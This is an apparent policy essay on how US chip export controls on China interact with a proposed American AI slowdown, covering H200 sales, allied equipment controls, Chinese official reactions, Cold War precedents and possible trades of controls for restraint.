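For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. In January, the month BIS opened the way for sales, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter essay, describes how the two governments' demands then conflicted. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told its companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. No buyer could satisfy both, and Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

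Beijing has also used mandates to create demand for domestic chips. Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. These rules guarantee that Huawei will have customers even where an Nvidia chip would be better or cheaper to run.

The block loosened slightly later in the year. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

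These chips match H100s in peak arithmetic speed, so the stock in Hong Kong equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so Washington would probably find it hard to stop the chips from moving on to the mainland. If Beijing let them in, China's compute would rise by 13 percent on IFP's count or 21 percent on ChinaTalk's. At IFP's rate of about three and a quarter months of lead per doubling of compute, that would shorten the American lead by two to four weeks.

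Part of China's chip shortage is evidently Beijing's choice, and Beijing can end that part whenever it likes. It turns away foreign chips while it is content to follow the United States and build up its own industry. During an American slowdown, extra compute might be enough for China to take the lead, and Beijing could decide that this matters more than Huawei's sales.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

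Huang argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market that Nvidia used to dominate. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of it before the controls. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share had fallen to 40 percent by 2025 and expects it to be 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 percent, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times.

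Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that losing sales slows a chip designer's progress, because sales pay for research and customers find faults in the software. It adds that the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional". Jordamøn blames the reversals as well as the restrictions. Each time Washington banned a chip, allowed it and then banned it again, Chinese planners had more reason to avoid building anything that depended on it.

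Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had made its choice long before. It launched its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, counts well over $150 billion in Chinese state support for the industry between 2014 and 2030. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AP that China's strategy is unlikely to change whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

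The H200 episode mostly supports this reply. Washington offered a chip better than anything Huawei could make, and Beijing stopped its companies from buying it in bulk. Several years of controls may be why Beijing no longer trusts American supply. But Huang's remedy is to sell the chips now, and offering them did not change Beijing's policy.

His argument also depends on Nvidia's sales displacing Huawei's. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so more Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's total for the next year or two. They could displace Huawei's chips later, once Huawei had capacity to spare. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the real constraint on Chinese chips is access to advanced manufacturing equipment. A factory that lacks the machines or the memory can't make more chips, even if it gets more orders.

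Demand does affect how hard China works on those machines. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, although overall chip investment dipped slightly. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's progress by making technology companies take domestic chips more seriously, but she expects this "to take a while". Huang may therefore be right about the 2030s but wrong about a slowdown that ends in 2029.

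### How much depends on the allies?

The United States can't maintain the equipment controls alone, because American companies create about 41 percent of the value in the chipmaking equipment market, and Europe and Japan create about 24 percent each. The allies block all sales of EUV machines to China, but their controls on DUV machines have large gaps, because a machine that one Chinese factory is barred from buying can often be sold legally to another.

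ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems, the more advanced kind, to China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also found that the large American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had each more than doubled the share of their revenue that came from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. American suppliers were therefore part of the problem, along with those in allied countries.

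In *The Lithography Loophole*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) calculate that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. They want a presumption of denial for the whole country, so that a machine can't reach SMIC through another buyer, and limits on servicing the machines China already has. The servicing limits are more useful during a slowdown, because a ban on new sales leaves the existing machines running.

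The allies have reasons to resist. CEPA's *Export Controls* describes years of complaints by European companies about American rules that apply to goods made outside the United States. The H200 sales probably strengthened the allies' resistance, because a Dutch minister asked by Washington to forgo sales of older machines can point out that Washington approved sales of a powerful AI chip and charged a tariff on them.

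China can also punish an ally directly. After Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths to Japan and put Japanese defence companies under its own export controls, according to Jiji Press's summary of the Commission's report. Beijing could use the same measures to press Tokyo over chipmaking equipment.

In a short slowdown, South Korea and Taiwan may matter more than the Netherlands or Japan. It takes a long time to produce finished AI chips with a new lithography machine, but Huawei can put foreign memory or processor dies into its products almost at once. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies because Huawei had hidden its orders behind shell companies, so even a willing ally can fail to enforce the controls. Memory is now Huawei's main shortage, so a similar lapse by a Korean memory maker would undermine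 the controls more in 2027 than a shipment of new DUV machines would.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the communist bloc through a body called CoCom, which is a partial precedent for the chip controls. The American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed the bloc's progress but did not prevent it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, reaches a similar conclusion about the chip controls. Delaying China would be enough for an American slowdown, provided the delay lasted long enough.

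### Two years against ten

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown without China can gain about one. Even a two-year slowdown that began in early 2027 would end in early 2029. Most estimates of when Chinese chip production could transform the contest are later than that.

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026), an essay that openly takes China's side. Mass production would come later. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has spoken of more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, but Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told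 The Cipher Brief that this isn't credible for the most advanced chips.

To compare the effects of policy and production directly, Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two American policies, counting the compute those companies rent. Under the looser policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, it enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

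| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The American advantage in 2027 depends almost entirely on American policy. At IFP's rate, an advantage of 12 to 1 gives about two and a half months more lead than one of 7 to 1. The conversion is rough, because IFP worked out its rate for leading laboratories and Rhodium compares whole countries. By 2030, fast growth in Chinese production would shorten the American lead by nearly six months, even under the stricter policy.

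So a two-year slowdown depends mainly on decisions in Washington, while a five-year one would also depend on what Chinese engineers achieve. Rhodium thinks the most likely American policy is a muddle between its two cases, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. That would probably leave enough of the gap for a one-year slowdown, especially if the American lead at the start were near the higher estimates. I am less confident that it would leave enough for two years.

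### Early signs of weakening

The earliest warning would be Beijing releasing the chips in Hong Kong or Nvidia including Chinese sales in its forecasts again. Chinese laboratories could then have much more compute within months. The first licensing decisions under the November rule will come at about the same time, since existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. If Washington routinely approved licences for ByteDance's landlords in Malaysia, the rule would remain in force but no longer serve its purpose.

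Signs of a production breakthrough would take longer to matter. The most important in the next two years would be a rise in the share of CXMT's memory chips that are usable, because Huawei could quickly put that memory into finished chips. Wilson, again citing Reuters, reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun building Chinese-designed DUV machines by July 2026. If SMIC started using them for its advanced chips, allied limits on sales and servicing would be much less effective. An EUV prototype that printed a working chip would get more press coverage, but it would probably affect the 2030s more than a slowdown that began in 2027.

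## Would Beijing read continued controls as a refusal of restraint?

Beijing probably would not read continued controls as a refusal of restraint, as long as Washington adds no new ones. In September 2026 Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States while nearly all the chip controls were in force, and its officials hardly mentioned them. In November Washington added a new control, and the next day two Chinese ministries threatened to respond. But Beijing is unlikely to accept an American slowdown as proof of restraint while the controls last, because Amodei designed his plan to protect the American lead.

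### What Amodei asks of Beijing

The third step of Amodei's plan is to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote to his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A Chinese official might well see a contradiction between an American slowdown and continued controls. In September Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also expected the measures against China to widen that lead. Suppose China is seven months behind, the controls add five months to the gap, and American laboratories then spend five months on safety. The laboratories have slowed down, but China is still seven months behind.

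"Holding the line" also understates what Amodei wants. The three bills he has asked Congress to pass would tighten the controls, for instance by pressing allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines.

Beijing also sees the two policies coming from different people. The US government runs the controls, while the slowdown is so far mostly a promise by companies, and Trump has rejected it. The controls are public and Chinese companies feel their effects, but Beijing can't easily observe a slowdown that happens largely inside American laboratories. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying it, but the one he names, METR, is an American organisation whose findings Beijing would have to take on trust.

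### When restraint is believable

Governments can't observe each other's intentions, so they look for actions that a hostile government would be unlikely to take. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal, because the sender usually has to give something up. Scrapping missiles is an example, since an aggressor would rather keep them. A promise of peace is less convincing because an aggressor can easily make one too.

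To see why the controls matter here, suppose Beijing thinks Washington is as likely to want mutual restraint as to want to lock in its lead.

1. A Washington that wants restraint would slow its laboratories with a probability of 90 percent.
2. If slowing down put the American lead at risk, a Washington that wanted to lock in that lead might do it with a probability of only 20 percent. Seeing a slowdown would then raise Beijing's belief in the good motive from 50 percent to about 82 percent (0.45 divided by 0.55).
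3. If the controls made slowing down safe, the second Washington might do it with a probability of 80 percent. The same slowdown would then raise Beijing's belief to only about 53 percent (0.45 divided by 0.85).

The better export controls protect the American lead, the easier it is for the United States to slow down, but the less Beijing learns from a slowdown about American willingness to show restraint. This is awkward for anyone who defends a slowdown by pointing to the chip gap.

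### Three readings

Beijing could treat the slowdown and the controls as separate policies, since a slowdown limits what American companies do themselves and the controls limit what they and others may sell to China. A country can cut its own arsenal while refusing to sell weapons to a rival, and the cuts are still real. On this reading, Beijing would judge the slowdown only by what Americans give up. Anthropic did give something up when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which would be odd if it cared only about holding China back. But the delay mostly hurts Anthropic in its competition with other American companies. To persuade Beijing, a slowdown would have to set the United States back in its competition with China.

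On the containment reading, the controls and the slowdown are parts of one plan to preserve the American lead. Much of the evidence for this reading comes from American sources. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead in AI development" and urges them not to make it easier for China to catch up. The United States gives up fairly little by denying chips to China, particularly while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so the controls do nothing to show good intentions. If the controls also protect the American lead during a slowdown, the slowdown does little to show good intentions either.

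Some Chinese commentators already extend this reading to American caution. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) discusses two cases from June. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had vetted. Hu argues that Washington used safety as a pretext to keep the best tools for Americans. If that view is common in Beijing, a slowdown that consisted of holding models back for longer tests would look like another way to deny China access to them.

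If Beijing reads the controls as containment, it could do something worse than refuse to cooperate. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that to China, an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window". A slowdown would at least keep that window open longer, while tighter controls would weaken China's position in the meantime.

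Beijing has lived with the main restrictions since 2022 and, according to the third reading, drew its conclusions about American intentions long ago. Almost any American government would now keep the controls, so Beijing learns very little when Washington does. Tightening them would give Beijing new information, but it requires little sacrifice from Washington, so Beijing has no reason to find it reassuring. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s that Washington approved fits this reading, since a government that saw the chip ban as the main test of American goodwill would probably have taken the chips.

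These readings lead to different predictions. If Beijing sees the controls as containment, it should refuse to discuss AI safety until Washington lifts them. If it already takes the controls for granted, it should talk while they stay in place and protest when Washington adds more. If it regards the controls and the slowdown as separate policies, it should respond to the slowdown on its merits.

### What Chinese officials said about Amodei's essay

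English-language accounts disagree about who in China said what. Stan attributes the remark about "technological hegemony" to the Commerce Ministry. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the Foreign Ministry as answering Amodei's call for limits on chip sales. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, claims that Xi Jinping called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

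The Chinese texts are clearer. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Foreign Ministry's exchange with reporters on 14 September. A reporter asked about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman, replied that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity, and that spreading "threat narratives" and pursuing confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. Neither the reporter nor Guo mentioned chips. The next day the ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" and argued that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

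The "Cold War" phrase came from the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. The Chinese original, which Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), gives the containment reading almost word for word. It argues that Amodei wants first to choke off China's supplies and widen the gap, and only then to negotiate a joint slowdown, on conditions. It accepts that fast progress in AI brings real dangers, including loss of control, but calls the idea of discussing global AI safety while containing China a fantasy.

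The Commerce Ministry's supposed remark is harder to confirm. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a Korean article with a chronology, dates a ministry statement to 9 September, three days before Amodei published. The ministry was responding to the American security agencies' accusations about distillation. It denied them and promised to retaliate against any crackdown, but also offered constructive talks on AI, which the two presidents had already agreed to hold. Stan's source for the later remark is the Global Times, so it is safer not to rely on it.

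The table sets out the main statements by Chinese ministries and the Global Times commentary, with what each was about.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Subject | Chip controls mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times | Amodei's essay | yes |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | Amodei's essay | no |
| 15 September | Foreign Ministry | the slowdown debate | no |
| 26 September | Foreign Ministry | results of the summit in Washington | no |
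| 17 November | Foreign Ministry | new rule on rented computing | yes |
| 17 November | Commerce Ministry | new rule on rented computing | yes |

The ministries attacked export controls when Washington added new ones. They did not do so in response to Amodei's essay, although he had asked for exactly the measures they oppose. That is some evidence against the containment reading, at least as an official position. But the Foreign Ministry may simply have seen no need to answer a company's chief executive in detail, and left that to the Global Times.

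### The September summit

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September gave Beijing a much better opportunity to link AI safety to chip controls. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to former Biden administration officials, the Chinese side had already tied progress to the removal of the controls at the first official talks on AI safety, in Geneva in May 2024.

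Export controls hardly came up this time. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety in New York on the Sunday before the summit and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, attended and said that nobody raised export controls, and that Washington had taken all national security controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. The Foreign Ministry then announced eight results of the summit, including a dialogue on AI risks, and left out its usual complaint about American technology restrictions. Chan found this "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden.

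Chan's explanation is that Beijing has grown confident in its own chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, which could make officials feel less exposed even while chips are scarce. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy, suggests instead that neither government would admit to having discussed a concession on chips, because strong groups in both capitals oppose any. He thinks Beijing probably sought private assurances that Washington would add no new controls.

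The summit is strong evidence against the most extreme form of the containment reading, in which Beijing refuses to talk at all while the controls last. It is much weaker evidence about how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown. A hotline is useful to Beijing whether or not it trusts Washington, but accepting limits on Chinese laboratories would hurt China if the United States were secretly racing ahead.

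### The November rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026), a Hong Kong report, gives the Foreign Ministry's response in Chinese. Guo accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. He called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad, and said it departed from the two sides' consensus.

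The Commerce Ministry went slightly further. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* carries its statement in English. The ministry accused Washington of departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", but it also asked the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation".

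The complaint about a broken consensus is standard. In May 2025, when Washington warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's Commerce Ministry said the guidance had seriously undermined the consensus from trade talks in Geneva, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Both times the ministry judged the new rule against the last deal but did not argue that the older controls had already broken that deal.

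The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes the understanding behind this, in which Washington adds no new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. The understanding was already under strain because American officials had repeatedly complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly or in smaller quantities than they expected. Triolo had predicted in September that Beijing would treat any new control as a breach of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025, and would retaliate with tighter limits on rare earths. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. Roberts was describing Beijing's reaction to new restrictions, so his remark need not contradict Chan's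 account of a more relaxed Beijing.

The evidence from September and November therefore fits the discounting reading best. It also suggests that Amodei's plan has a timing problem, because a new law against selling chipmaking equipment to China would look like a breach of the truce whatever American laboratories were doing. The two governments expected to hold their first AI dialogue around the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the hardware dispute might affect the talks.

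Neither ministry connected the November rule with the American slowdown, though. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the Global Times, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, that Washington had issued the rule hastily, under domestic political pressure and amid power struggles between departments. If officials in Beijing share that view, they may infer less from the rule about how Washington would behave in a slowdown. But they may also conclude that Washington can't keep a bargain, which would hurt cooperation just as much.

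### Chinese experts who want cooperation

Several Chinese experts criticise Amodei but still favour working with the United States. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy told Lianhe Zaobao that measures like Amodei's can have a legitimate basis in security or intellectual property. He said they become competition policy if they are ultimately judged by whether they slow Chinese AI.

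This is a useful test, but only some of the current proposals clearly pass it. Protecting the weights of a frontier model from thieves makes sense whoever the thieves are. A rule against renting chips to Chinese companies for ordinary commercial models is much harder to justify without mentioning the race. Amodei justifies his measures both with and without reference to the race, but Chinese critics quote his statement that they would widen the American lead.

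Sun thinks the two sides disagree more about who writes the safety rules and how to balance safety against development than about whether safety matters. He recommends starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University added that China takes the safety of its models seriously but objects when outsiders describe its AI as a threat. Both men think the cooperation Americans propose is lopsided, but they still want at least a minimum of cooperation.

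The experts quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* are harsher about motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance said that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. Xiang's point is stronger because it would be true even if Amodei's motives were pure. Amodei's best answer is that only a secure lead would make it safe for Washington to negotiate. That explains why the United States might want the controls, but it gives China no reason to accept them.

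Even Hu's July commentary, which accuses the United States of playing the villain, ends by urging the two countries to manage AI's risks together. But its complaints go well beyond chips. Hu cites press reports that the National Security Agency worked with Anthropic to use its Mythos model in cyberattacks, and that American forces used an xAI model in lethal operations. Slowing the training of new models would not address those complaints if the military kept finding uses for existing ones.

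### The Cold War precedent

The United States has reached security agreements with a rival while denying it technology. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export restrictions on the communist bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members kept common lists of banned goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, and each enforced them under its own laws. They dissolved CoCom in 1994.

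CoCom was operating in May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences. It was still operating in December 1987, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. That year Washington was even pressing its allies to enforce the controls more strictly, after learning that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

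Moscow also dropped a link like the one Beijing made in Geneva in 2024. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would not agree to large missile cuts unless Reagan restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme. Moscow feared that the programme would give the United States a technological advantage the Soviet Union couldn't match. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range (INF) missiles, and ten months later he signed the INF treaty while the American programme continued. Fear that an opponent is trying to lock in its lead evidently doesn't always prevent an agreement.

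The comparison is weakest on the point that matters most for AI, because export controls deny China the chips that any agreement to limit AI development would probably have to count. The Soviet Union could build its own missiles, so CoCom did not determine how many it had, and the treaties limited weapons that both sides had in large numbers. Such an AI agreement would then require Beijing to accept a limit on chips that Washington was already keeping scarce.

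The Soviet Union was also roughly equal to the United States in long-range nuclear forces by 1972, so it could accept a freeze. Freezing the AI frontier today would leave China about seven months behind. Verification was easier too, because satellites could count missile silos. They can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers.

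Trade and arms control were partly linked during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I in 1972, during détente, when Washington was loosening its restrictions on trade with the Soviet Union, and they signed a trade agreement a few months later. SALT I therefore shows that old controls can survive alongside a treaty, but it is poor evidence that a government can tighten controls and gain its rival's trust at the same time. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for that, although the Soviet Union had far less power to retaliate through trade than China now has with its rare earths.

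### Public statements and private beliefs

The ministries made all their statements for an audience. An angry statement can be meant to win better terms in the next deal, and silence can hide a weakness. The Foreign Ministry's silence about the controls in September could mean that Beijing no longer cares much about them, or that it cared a great deal and was protecting a truce that kept new controls away.

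China's censorship widens the gap between public and private views. In November, experts told the Global Times that the new rule would not hold back Chinese AI. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect of the chip rules and the measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. His online post, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down. Officials may well share Chen's worries while expressing the same confidence in public as the experts in the Global Times.

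*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) offers a rare personal view from inside a Chinese laboratory. It translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over much of his own work within a year. Liu sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway. He says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. In the passages Zhang quotes, he expresses a fear of concentrated power and does not mention chip controls. Removing the controls would not, by itself, convince someone like Liu that America was showing restraint. He is only one engineer, though, and he says in the post that he is leaving things out for fear of the censors.

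Internal documents would show what Beijing's leaders believe, but outsiders are unlikely to see any for decades. Until then, the conduct of Chinese negotiators is a better guide than press statements. If they again made relief from the controls a condition for discussing AI safety, as American officials say they did in 2024, that would be a strong sign that Beijing had stopped discounting the controls.

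## Could the controls be traded for Chinese restraint?

Washington could probably trade some of its export controls for Chinese restraint, but Nvidia's H200 chip would be a weak offer because Beijing mostly rejects it. Beijing would value rented computing, memory and chipmaking machines more. If China broke the agreement, Washington could cut off the rented computing but couldn't take back the memory or the machines.

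The two governments have shown no sign of negotiating such a trade. Before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen in November, their agenda covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). China could agree to all of these without slowing its AI laboratories.

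### Four policies during a slowdown

The table assumes that the United States starts with a seven-month lead. It uses IFP's rate of about three and a quarter months of lead for each doubling of the compute advantage.

| Policy | Effect on the lead | What Beijing would probably infer | Can Washington undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls | none | little, since it already takes them for granted | yes |
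| Tighten them | about three and a quarter months longer, since Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 to 12 times | Washington has broken the trade truce | yes, unless Congress makes them law |
| Sell chips in return for verified limits | 1 to 1.5 months shorter for every million H200s | Washington will give something up for safety | it can stop later sales, but delivered chips stay |
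| Relax controls on memory and tools | shorter within months for memory, mostly after 2029 for tools | Washington no longer wants to contain China | barely |

Tightening the controls would help the American lead most. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also give Washington its best chance of working with China on safety. At IFP's rate, if China copied nothing, a 12-month lead would take a compute advantage of about 13 to 1 and a 24-month lead more than 160 to 1, so the lower figure is plausible and the upper one doubtful. Anthropic expects AI to help develop its successors faster, which could lengthen the lead, but the effect would have to be very large to reach 24 months.

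Selling chips would reassure Beijing only if Washington clearly gave something up. Beijing can learn little about Washington's intentions from the H200 sales approved in January, because they earn money for Nvidia and tariffs for the US government. Even a government bent on containing China might approve them for the revenue.

Relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools would be the most convincing concession, but also the most dangerous. Alan Estevez, a former head of American export controls, says Chinese chipmakers are "impaired by the toolmaking controls" (quoted by the law firm Covington, 2026). An EUV machine sold in 2027 would add little to China's compute during a two-year slowdown, but it could print chips for many years afterwards. Washington could forbid ASML to service the machine, and its output would then decline gradually.

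Foreign memory would help China much sooner. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so eight million foreign stacks would let Huawei finish another million chips if it had enough processor dies. Those chips would provide about 760,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Washington could stop the supply at any time, but Huawei would keep the chips it had already finished.

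### Delivered chips and broken promises

Trading chips for restraint favors China, because it would keep the chips even if it stopped restraining itself. If Washington shipped a million H200s at once in return for a promise, China's compute would rise by 36 percent on delivery, by ChinaTalk's count. Washington would then have nothing left to withhold if China broke the promise.

Phased sales reduce the risk. Washington could send about 42,000 chips a month for two years and stop if China broke the limit. If inspectors took three months to notice a violation, China would get about 125,000 chips while it was cheating, which would shorten the American lead by about six days. China couldn't undo its earlier months of restraint, so the exchange up to the violation would have been roughly even.

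But Beijing would keep its promise partly to get the next delivery, and it would lose that reason after the last one. An agreement without an end date avoids this problem only if Beijing still wants the deliveries as Huawei's chips improve.

If both countries agreed on a maximum size for training runs, China could work at full speed until it reached that size, and it might receive chips for months before the limit restricted it. Washington could hold back the first delivery until that point, or ask for a limit that restricted China immediately, such as one on the size of its largest clusters.

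Renting chips avoids the recall problem, because the chips stay in the provider's data centers. The provider can cut off a customer at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, Chinese companies rent through the big American cloud providers. Rhodium says Washington would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, since a customer with other suppliers has less to lose from being cut off.

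Having Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies would have another advantage for Washington. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) notes that American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries for this reason, which makes renting from American companies less attractive to Beijing.

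Tan wrote in May that Washington could impose cloud controls only once, so acting early would give up leverage for later. BIS imposed them in November but kept the power to decide each licence separately. It could license data centres whose Chinese tenants accepted limits on what they train, and let the licences lapse if the tenants broke those limits.

### Trading a threat

Washington could also offer not to impose a new control. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. It recommends using the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. This removes much of the asymmetry, because Washington would deliver nothing that it couldn't withdraw and could carry out the threat if China cheated.

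There is a precedent in trade. In 2025 Washington extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and Beijing responded with sweeping limits on rare earths. According to Tan, both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Washington suspended only the new rule and kept the old ones. Beijing's complaints about broken truces imply that it wants this kind of bargain.

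The precedent is weaker for AI, because each side could see whether the other was shipping goods, and restraint in AI would be harder to see. The precedent also shows that China can make threats of its own. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, Tan reports, and American weapons makers need them.

Congress could make the threat of new controls harder to trade by writing them into law. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that lawmakers will attach more export controls to the annual defence bill. A president can't offer to hold back a control that the law already requires, so a bill meant to support bargaining would need to let the president waive the controls in return for a verified agreement. But a president who simply wanted to sell chips could find an excuse to use the waiver, unless Congress had to approve it.

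### Managing the ratio of compute

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose that the United States control the size of its compute lead over China as well as the quality of the chips it exports. Before 2022, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then set out to keep as large a lead as possible. The second Trump administration has returned to the generational approach and plans to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that enough older chips can still train competitive models.

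Under their plan, Washington would sell only chips that match what Chinese firms already make in commercial quantities. The H200 would have failed this test in April, when they wrote, because it had 32 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Washington would also limit the number of chips sold so that the American advantage, which they put between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, stayed at around 8 or 9 to 1.

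The January rule's cap, half of Nvidia's American sales, could still let China buy two million H200s. Taking the American stock as 14.4 million H100-equivalents and the advantage as 10 to 1, the difference looks like this:

1. China has 1.44 million H100-equivalents.
2. An advantage of 8 to 1 would allow it 1.8 million, which leaves room for 360,000 H200s. The sales would shorten the American lead by about a month.
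3. Two million H200s would raise China's total to 3.44 million and cut the advantage to about 4 to 1. The lead would shrink by about four months.

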